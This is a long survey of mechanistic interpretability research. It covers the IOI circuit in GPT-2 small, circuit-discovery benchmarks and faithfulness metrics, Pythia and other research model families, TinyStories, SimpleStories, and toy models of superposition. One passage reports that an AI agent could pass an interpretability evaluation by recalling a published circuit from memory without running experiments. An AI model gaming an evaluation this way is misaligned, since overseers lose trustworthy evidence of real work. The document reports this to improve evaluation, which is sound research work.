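Wang and colleagues specified the word at which each head does its job, but most automatic methods treat a connection as equally relevant at every word. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that a connection with an effect of +5 at one word and −5 at another then appears to have no effect, because the two cancel out. They ranked the connections for IOI in GPT-2 small with and without this cancellation, and the top 1% differed by 17.1%. When they used the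 same ranking method on different samples of prompts, the top 1% differed by 3.9%.

A task may not have a single correct circuit. Rai and colleagues cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) for the finding that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. If that is common, a method could find a good circuit and still score badly.

The IOI circuit's fame creates another problem now that AI agents do some interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which the language model Claude identifies the circuit, names the 2022 paper and lists the main classes of head from memory. An agent could therefore produce much of the expected answer without running an experiment.

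### Networks built around a known mechanism

Another option is to build a network whose mechanism is known from the start. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such networks. One reverses a list. The other computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so a, x, b, x becomes 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

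ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from other inputs, which was its standard procedure. The correct circuits were known with certainty in this case, but the score still depended heavily on how the researchers disabled the connections.

Compiled networks also have much tidier weights than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on GPT-2. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, is meant to close this gap. Its networks are trained on their tasks with a procedure that pushes chosen components into the roles of a known circuit. This makes the weights more realistic, but people still choose the mechanism, and ordinary training might have produced a different one.

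The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, covers several tasks and models, including IOI in GPT-2 small. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating a particular variable inside the network. For ordinary language models, MIB scores circuits at a range of sizes by their faithfulness, meaning how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, rather than by how closely they match a hand-made circuit. Two quite different circuits can therefore both score well, but the benchmark also has the weaknesses of faithfulness as a measure.

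### How the intervention affects the result

A circuit's faithfulness depends partly on what a researcher puts in place of the activations outside it. Suppose a head outputs 10 on every prompt, and a later layer works properly only when it receives that 10. The head carries no information about John or Mary, but replacing its output with zero would still cause a large error. Replacing it with its average, which is also 10, would change nothing. Wang and colleagues tried replacing activations with zero and got noisy results.

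The team took the average over prompts with three different names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the signal that some name is repeated.

The faithfulness score also depends on the formula used. Rai and colleagues first subtract the gap that remains when the whole circuit is disabled. If that gap were 1 point for the original circuit, its faithfulness would be (3.10 − 1) / (3.56 − 1), or 82%.

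In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that seemingly minor choices of this kind can considerably change the scores of published circuits. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. The 87% is best read as the result of one reasonable test and shouldn't be compared with figures from papers that disabled components differently.

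A researcher can also intervene more precisely, changing activations along a single direction instead of replacing a head's whole output, to test whether that direction carries, say, the position of "John". This can mislead in a different way, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* used IOI as one of its examples. The problem can be illustrated with a tiny network that takes an input x, computes a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and outputs 2b + c. The output is always x and comes entirely from c, because b is always zero and a doesn't affect the output.

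Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1), and patches in values from a run on 3, which gives (3, 0, 3). The patch covers only the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes a and b, so it adds 1 to a and b and gives (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as one would expect if this direction carried x. But the output changed because of b, which never varies in normal use, while c stayed at 1.

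The dispute between that paper and the reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues is mostly about directions that researchers find by optimisation. It casts less doubt on the evidence for the position signal in the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' whole outputs with outputs the same heads had produced on real prompts.

### Does GPT-2 small really do the task?

Published accuracy figures for GPT-2 small on IOI range from 13% to over 99%. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but that the right name's probability averaged only 49%. Other words therefore often compete with both names, so a test that requires the right name to be the model's next word will give a lower score.

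Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a test of this kind and found that the model passed on 79.7% of prompts. Most of the failures were on prompts in which someone gave "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of these and 7.5% of the others. They first suspected an SAE feature labeled "cryptographic keys", but removing it did not help. A simpler explanation may be that "the keys to" is often followed by a phrase such as "the house", which their test would count as a failure.

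*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) concludes that GPT-2 small does not solve IOI. In its tests, the right name was the top prediction only 13% of the time and ranked above the wrong name only 57% of the time. Other groups measured about 99% on the second comparison, so stricter scoring can't explain the 57%, and the prompts or the code must differ in some important way. The low figure is probably the exception, since at least three groups report nearly perfect scores, but it shows that even a familiar task needs an exact description.

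### Prompts that need a different explanation

The simple rule suggests that the model can be misled by a prompt in which both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues created such prompts by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

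The prediction succeeded, but the result also shows that the rule is incomplete. If the model dropped every repeated name, it would have no name left, yet it still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) extends the test to prompts that mention Mary three times and John twice. A circuit that suppressed the most repeated name would answer "John".

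The order of the names also matters. The original prompts included both "John and Mary" and "Mary and John", and Wang and colleagues described one circuit for all of them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For each head that contributes to the answer, their method finds the earlier outputs that cause it to attend where it does. When they grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were, the prompts for GPT-2 small split cleanly by name order.

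Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives different information in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair". That feature would not work when the correct name comes first, and the head then relies on more general cues about repeated structure. The split into two groups does not depend on these descriptions. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a test for fitting better than chance.

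Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one kind of IOI prompt works on another. Their variants included both name orders, a passive form, an extra sentence about Mary, a third person, and "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and kept the top 5% of connections. They then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from another variant and compared its performance with that of the circuit found on that variant. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit fell short by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

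| Model | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

None of the seven pairs transferred in both directions on GPT-2 small, including the four where the model was at least 94.8% accurate on both variants. Low accuracy could be part of the reason for the other three, since the model was right only 60.8% of the time with three people and 68.4% with the extra sentence.

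In the six pairs where transfer worked only one way, one circuit may contain everything the other needs, plus some extra parts, so these pairs don't prove that the mechanisms are separate. Only the pair that failed in both directions is strong evidence of different mechanisms. Still, the results show that a circuit from one template can't be assumed to explain the whole task.

A faithful "IOI circuit" could be several mechanisms joined together, and a high faithfulness score would not reveal this. Rai and colleagues also used a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue a repeating list of names. The circuit for this task scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than no circuit at all, and the IOI circuit scored only 0.24 on the lists. They then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt. It scored 0.63 on both, as good as the dedicated circuits, which scored 0.63 and 0.60 on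 their own tasks. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of those circuits.

### Three heads in one model and two in another

All the results so far for GPT-2 small come from one training run. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture from Mistral, a Stanford project unrelated to the French company. Those five models differed from one another only in their random seeds.

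The test used pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. In one, John gives Mary a drink, and in the other, Mary gives John a drink. He and his colleagues ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a few heads at the final word with their outputs from the second. They counted the replacement as successful if the model then preferred "John". They looked for the smallest set of heads whose replacement succeeded on more than 90% of 2,048 prompt pairs, trying every combination of each model's 14 most influential heads and every pair among all 144.

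| Model | Task accuracy | Success of best pair | Smallest sufficient set | Success of that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |

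The three heads that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads in the original circuit. This is good support for that part of the 2022 account, because they searched by a different method and did not start from its classes. Finding only three heads doesn't conflict with the original total of 26, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads outside their circuit, while He and colleagues left them running and looked for the few heads that could redirect the answer.

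The number of heads needed depends on the threshold. GPT-2 small only just passes 90% with three heads, and two of the five Stanford models only just pass with two. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads, and the Stanford models need two or three. The Stanford models also had different training data and a slightly different attention calculation from GPT-2 small, so the best evidence that seeds matter is the differences among the Stanford models at 95%.

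Each pair in those five models has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, whereas the three heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8. GPT-2 small, the most studied copy of this architecture, may therefore be slightly unusual, just as the original BERT was compared with its retrained copies.

### Which parts of the finding carry over

Head numbers such as 9.9 and 8.6 apply only to the original weights. The number of heads that can redirect the answer also varies, even between models with almost the same accuracy. These comparisons don't show whether the eight backup heads are typical, because He and colleagues did not look for backups.

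The connections between heads and the signals that the name movers receive both depend on the prompt. Which aspect of the prompt matters seems to vary between models. Franco and colleagues found that the circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, grouped mainly by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Spanish and Portuguese prompts were harder to separate than the others, but with only four languages this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

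The clearest recurring finding is that a few heads at the final word can determine which name the model chooses. He and colleagues repeated their test on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. In each, they found a set of three to seven heads, out of at least 336, that redirected the answer more than 90% of the time.

It is less clear that these heads do the same jobs as the ones in GPT-2 small. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* looked for the kinds of head found in GPT-2 small in three models of about a billion parameters each, and warns that a head can have the expected attention pattern without contributing to the answer.

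Mamba, a recurrent architecture, has no attention heads, so it has to solve the task in another way. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a 370-million-parameter version shifts the information about each name one position forward and does much of the remaining computation in layer 39.

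## Pythia and TinyStories, model families built for research

OpenAI released only the finished weights of GPT-2 small, so nobody can find out when its name mover heads formed or what training text came just before. In 2023 two groups released models they had trained for research. Pythia is a family of ordinary language models in many sizes, with copies saved throughout training. The TinyStories models learned from simple children's stories, and some have only one layer.

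### What a family adds to a single model

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced 16 transformers trained on the Pile, a public collection of English documents. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with one model of each size trained on the full Pile and another on a version without near-duplicate documents. EleutherAI later added sizes of 14 and 31 million parameters.

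Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in total. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. None of the other model families they surveyed had more than 30. Researchers can use the checkpoints to see roughly when a mechanism appears, and can compare the eight model sizes to see whether it appears in all of them.

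Pythia models trained on the same version of the Pile read the same text in the same order. At step 50,000, the 70-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models had seen identical data, so differences in data can't explain why one has a mechanism that the other lacks, although their learning rates did differ. The release includes a tool that rebuilds every batch of training text. If a mechanism appears between steps 50,000 and 51,000, a researcher can look up what the model read in between, although that is still 2.1 billion tokens.

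Biderman and colleagues prioritized this consistency over performance. For example, they used the same batch size for all the models, although the usual advice was to use smaller batches for smaller models. The models still performed about as well as others of their size.

### Does it matter when a model reads a text?

Several members of the Pythia team expected models to memorise text better if it appeared late in training. To test this, they gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They knew the order of the training data, so they could tell when each memorised sequence had appeared.

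If when a sequence appears in training doesn't affect whether it is memorised, memorised sequences should turn up at a constant rate, and the number per batch should follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of two per batch, about 14% of batches would contain none. If the rate were instead one per batch in the first half of training and three in the second, the average would still be two, but about 21% of batches would contain none.

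The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted the constant rate extremely well. A developer therefore can't keep a model from memorising private text by placing that text at the beginning or end of training. Biderman and colleagues suggest placing it at the beginning anyway, because the developer can then discover the problem before training ends. They chose the length of 32 tokens largely arbitrarily, since trying every reasonable combination of lengths would have taken about as much compute as retraining all the models.

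Knowing the order of the training data also makes it possible to repeat part of the training with one change. For four model sizes, the team went back to a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens before the end and trained on the same text again, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four models then chose fewer stereotyped pronouns for people in various occupations, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Comparing models trained on different datasets would not have isolated the effect of the pronouns. The team did only one such run per size, however, so the results don't show how much the effect varies by chance.

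In a third study, they found that after about 65,000 training steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about things mentioned more often in the training data. This link was largely absent from smaller models, so someone who studied only those would have missed it.

### Heads that swap jobs

Pythia also made it possible to follow the IOI circuit through training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four simple tasks: IOI, completing the years of a war, matching a verb to its subject and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. Testing every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they estimated each connection's importance from gradients. They then looked for the smallest circuit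 that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

Most of the models learned each task after a similar number of tokens, whatever their size. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on IOI. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster, and on IOI the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

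The heads responsible for each function kept changing during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), stopped doing this late in training, just as head 11.0 began to. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. An analysis of the final weights alone would not have shown that other heads had once performed these functions.

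Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the method had stayed the same while the heads changed. They measured three links in the IOI circuit:

1. from the name movers and copy suppression heads (which lower the scores of names that have already appeared) to the output
2. from the S-inhibition heads to those heads
3. from the induction and duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads

To score each link, they divided the effect of disabling that link's heads by the effect of disabling everything that could act on the same target. If disabling the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers reduced the gap between "Mary" and "John" by 3 points, and disabling all input from earlier heads reduced it by 4, the score would be 75%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores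 did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed.

This is good evidence that the circuit's outline is not peculiar to GPT-2 small. But two models can share the three links and still differ in detail. For instance, the 160-million-parameter model doesn't use duplicate token heads, though the larger ones do. Copy suppression heads help the Pythia models by lowering the score for "John", whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score for "Mary". Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that all their models come from one family.

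Another drawback of using one family is that anything its models share could explain why they agree. For example, in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024), Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues tracked the weights that convert Pythia's final vectors into scores for tokens. The weights wandered at first, then settled into two groups on either side of zero, after about 80,000 steps in the 70-million-parameter model and 105,000 in the 160-million-parameter one. The team suggests that developers could stop training at that point to save energy. However, all Pythia models follow a schedule that shrinks the learning rate during training, which would make any weights settle. The different timing at the two sizes suggests that the schedule isn't the whole explanation, but a family trained on several schedules would be a better test.

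### Ten seeds at five sizes

The original Pythia had one training run for each size and dataset. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. The new runs differ from the originals in initial weights and data order.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same across seeds, and so was the course of training. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, began to improve at around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The probe results also followed very similar curves at different model sizes, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. These high correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly anyway.

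Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. From step 10,000 onwards it was about 0.5. If chance would produce 25% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means two models gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two runs with the same overall score can therefore get quite different questions right, which matters when explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

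In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, training error spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped. A group with only one such run would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an unusual model, perhaps without knowing it. Statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, diverged from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell. They were not much use as an early warning, though, because reliably predicting the final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

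Scores on gender-bias tests varied a lot between seeds, as they had for the 25 copies of BERT. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. They could be right, but their results don't show which explanation is correct.

### When does a finding about one model apply to another?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability researchers have no clear way to tell whether findings from the few models they study apply to language models in general. They usually want to make such general claims, much as a psychologist tests some people to learn about human minds. A psychologist can at least say which population the sample is meant to represent, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

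It is also unclear what would count as finding the same circuit in two models. Head numbers are no help, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. If heads 9.6 and 9.9 swapped all their weights, the network would compute exactly the same thing. Trott proposes five ways in which components of different models might correspond:

| Axis | What the models have in common | Example of a claim |
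|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both models have heads that copy a name |
| Developmental | The time in training when they appear | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Their absolute or relative depth | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | Their connections to other components | The heads read from heads in the previous layer |
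| Configurational | Their geometry | The heads' weights lie in a similar region of weight space |

A finding can generalise along some of these axes and fail along others. The IOI results from Tigges et al., for instance, mostly concern the functional, developmental and relational axes. The comparison by He et al. of GPT-2 small with five models that differ only in seed partly concerned the positional axis.

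Trott tested two of the axes on "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ran them all on a laptop. For each head, he measured the share of attention that went to the preceding token, averaged across tokens in sentences from ten stories.

In nearly every model, strong 1-back attention emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent than the timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. *Start Making Sense(s)* had found a similar pattern for heads that disambiguate words.

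The regular timing may be partly due to Pythia's shared training recipe. Van der Wal and colleagues noticed that the models' internal representations changed fastest at around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked. If it had peaked later in all the models, the heads might have formed later too. But Tigges and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had seen induction heads form after 2 to 5 billion tokens in other models, so the recipe is unlikely to explain everything. Trott's measure also covers only where the heads attend, not whether they do the same job in every model or whether the model uses them at all.

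One objection to Trott's proposal is that most models come without seeds or checkpoints, so nobody can make these comparisons. Trott concedes this and adds that the available models are not a representative sample, because companies and research groups build them for their own purposes. But he thinks a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate. Researchers can use Pythia and the newer OLMo 2 family, and they don't need every axis in every study. Comparing positions, for example, requires no checkpoints.

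This seems right, but Pythia's extra seeds only cover models up to 410 million parameters, so there is little evidence of this kind about models that can do difficult tasks.

Another objection is that automatic tools may soon find the circuits in any new model, making it unnecessary to generalise from old ones. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the thousands of resulting circuits resemble each other. He partly accepts a third objection, agreeing that two circuits probably only have to do the same job to count as the same, but he would be more confident in a match if they also formed at the same time or had the same connections.

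### Stories for a three-year-old

Very small language models usually write nonsense, which is a problem for researchers who want a simpler model than the smallest Pythia. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether this happens because English itself is too hard for such models or because ordinary training text covers too many subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three-year-old would understand. With only this instruction, the models wrote very repetitive stories, so for each story Eldan and Li gave them a random verb, noun and adjective to include, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", from a list of about 1,500 words. They often also asked for a feature such as a bad ending.

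The models trained on TinyStories have between about 1 and 33 million parameters, and training one typically took less than a day on a single graphics processor. GPT-4 graded their writing as if a student had written it. Given the start of a story about a sad talking pumpkin, a model with 28 million parameters and eight layers scored 9 out of 10 for both grammar and consistency. A single-layer model with 21 million parameters scored 7 for grammar but only 3 for consistency, writing that the pumpkin "was so happy to speak with the pumpkin". GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, drifted into what reads like an interview about American football.

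Eldan and Li also found the small models easier to interpret. In a model with few layers, some attention heads attended mainly to nearby words and others to words that mattered to the story, such as the characters. Many neurons responded to words that played the same role in a sentence. These were early observations from a few models and were not tested systematically. The BERT neuron with three apparent meanings is a reason to be cautious about such findings, since researchers normally study a TinyStories model on only one kind of text.

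Interpretability researchers have mainly used the models to try new designs with little compute. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used the stories to train transformers that learn to switch off some of their own components. Other researchers have used them for bilinear MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums instead of applying the usual nonlinear function. Researchers can then work out from the weights alone which input tokens favour which outputs.

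### What SimpleStories fixed

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found several faults in the TinyStories dataset, which they describe in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. About 59% of the stories contain the phrase "once upon a time". Some are duplicates, contain garbled characters or describe violence in graphic detail. The stories also have no labels, so a researcher who wants to probe for sad stories, for example, has to label them first.

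The replacement dataset has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. For each story, Finke and colleagues specified a theme, topic, style and narrative device, which serve as labels. They also specified the first letter and part of speech of the opening word to prevent thousands of identical openings. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of the stories. Finke and colleagues also released the code that generates the stories, so others can make their own versions.

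Researchers trained one single-layer bilinear model on TinyStories and another on SimpleStories to see whether the data affects what a network learns. They ranked about 10 million pairs of input and output tokens by the strength of the link between them. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the start of a story to "once", and 6% to 10% of the strongest links involved garbled characters. In the SimpleStories model, nearly all of the top links joined two pieces of one word, such as "anx" and "iety". Some findings from TinyStories models could therefore be a side effect of how GPT-3.5 tends to begin stories.

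The labels are only partly reliable. A language model given the stories identified the topic 49% of the time but the style only 14.5%. Probes on the trained networks mostly did better. As a control, probes on a network with random weights reached only about 40% of the accuracy of probes on the trained network.

The new models, which have 1.25 to 35 million parameters, also scored higher for quality than the largest TinyStories model. Much of the improvement came from a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, compared with 50,257 for GPT-2's tokenizer. Finke and colleagues did not try such a tokenizer on the old stories, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the new stories are. They also warn that the parameter counts in the old models' names exclude the parameters that represent the vocabulary, so "TinyStories-33M" has 68 million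 in total.

### What a model of children's stories cannot show

TinyStories models contain very little knowledge about the world. When asked what language people speak in France, the 28-million-parameter model answered English and the one-layer model answered Spanish. A four-layer model with 33 million parameters answered correctly. The models are therefore poorly suited to studying how networks store and retrieve facts, and they can't write code or do mathematics. *Self-Ablating Transformers* expects networks trained on such simple text to develop simpler circuits, such as indirect object identification (IOI), but probably not very intricate ones.

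SimpleStories includes themes such as deception and scheming so that researchers can study ideas relevant to AI safety. However, a probe that picks out stories about deception detects a property of the text. It wouldn't show what happens inside a model that is deceiving its user, because the SimpleStories models have no users and no reason to deceive anyone.

A negative result is still informative, because a method that can't explain a one-layer network that writes simple stories is unlikely to explain a large one. Success is weaker evidence because, as Nanda said of Othello-GPT, a small network with a simple task may be much tidier than a large one.

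### OLMo and the newer open families

Pythia is now old. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), notes that even Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Many researchers who need a more capable model with checkpoints have turned to Ai2's OLMo family. Tigges and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. By February 2026, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* could describe the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints to study training. It used Pythia only to check that the results were not specific to OLMo.

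Using several families also helps with the problem of a shared recipe. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which models acquire skills in OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and LLM360, another open family. It leaves out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters, which make up most of the sizes with extra seeds, because they performed too poorly. The only remaining size with ten seeds is 410 million, and two of those runs went wrong.

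Unlike Pythia's, OLMo's checkpoints also cover post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 has separate versions of the same 7-billion-parameter base model for step-by-step reasoning and for conversation, with checkpoints after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these, along with checkpoints from OLMo 2 and the open family Apertus, to study how post-training changes the way a model uses the information it represents. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) follows individual neurons through 43 checkpoints of OLMoE, a version of OLMo that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token.

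Few developers release this much. In the October lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as models with only public weights, and Pythia, OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project as ones whose training data and code are public too. NVIDIA's Nemotron falls in between because the company has published much, but not all, of its training data. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) ranked the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 first among fully open base models of its size. On most tests, the model scored a few points below the best models with only public weights.

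On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, which it describes as bringing Pythia's approach to newer models. Olmicro comes in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with a total of 1,707 checkpoints. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could retrain it with a different seed.

Olmicro is not a direct replacement for Pythia. Its larger models were pretrained on far more text than its smaller ones, with totals ranging from 423 billion to about 5 trillion tokens, so comparing the finished models mixes the effect of size with that of the amount of training. Its architecture also differs, with four-fifths of the layers recurrent and only one-fifth using full attention, so researchers have far fewer places to look for induction heads or name movers.

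## From a toy model of superposition to public sparse autoencoders

With open weights and checkpoints, a researcher can read every activation in a model, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small Anthropic language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition is the cause, researchers need a way to find the overlapping directions. The work that led to public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began with very small networks, the simplest of which had a weight matrix of two numbers.

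### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. They made up the features themselves. Each one is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is the list of features, W is the matrix that compresses it, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, which expands the compressed list again, and b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

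Suppose there are two features and only one number to store them in. W = [1, 0] keeps the first feature and throws away the second, and W = [0, 1] does the reverse. W = [1, −1] stores both, with opposite signs. With b = 0, it works like this:

| Features | Stored number | Expanded | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
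| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

The model rebuilds either feature perfectly when it occurs alone and fails only when both are active. ReLU is essential because it removes the false −0.8 in the first row. Without ReLU, a model never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

Whether sharing reduces the error therefore depends on how often the features are active together. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S and both are equally important, the average error from sharing is p²/3. Storing only one feature and always guessing the other's average value gives an error of p/3 − p²/4.

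| How often each feature is active | Error if one is dropped | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| One time in ten | 0.031 | 0.003 |

In this simplified comparison, sharing is better when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. A trained network can also adjust b and the size of its weights, so it would switch at a somewhat different point. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found that these networks also switched abruptly.

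Larger versions produced more elaborate arrangements. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs across a wide range of sparsities, so each used half a dimension. At other sparsities they formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues found these shapes almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some were specific to the toy model. They also said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. They had shown that superposition can arise through ordinary training in a network whose features are known.

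They released the code with a notebook that reproduces some of the figures. People still use the model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trains versions with 1,000 features to study why larger networks perform better, and finds that weight decay is a good way to control the amount of superposition. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly return to toy models to study the spurious connections that overlapping features create between parts of a network.

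### Recovering planted features

The toy model suggested that a network's features could be hidden, but it did not supply a way to find them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried one in an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They planted the answer in advance:

1. Choose random directions to serve as the true features, twice as many as there are dimensions.
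2. Create fake activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time. Make some directions more common than others, and make some tend to occur together.
3. Train an autoencoder with one hidden layer to rebuild the activations, with a penalty on the total size of its hidden values.
4. For each planted direction, find the most similar learned direction, and average the similarities.

If the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the closest learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the similarities are 1 and 0.8 and the score is 0.9.

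The three had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well using the wrong directions, and it did when the penalty was too low. But it recovered the planted directions across an almost tenfold range of penalties, and it still found nearly all of them when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary.

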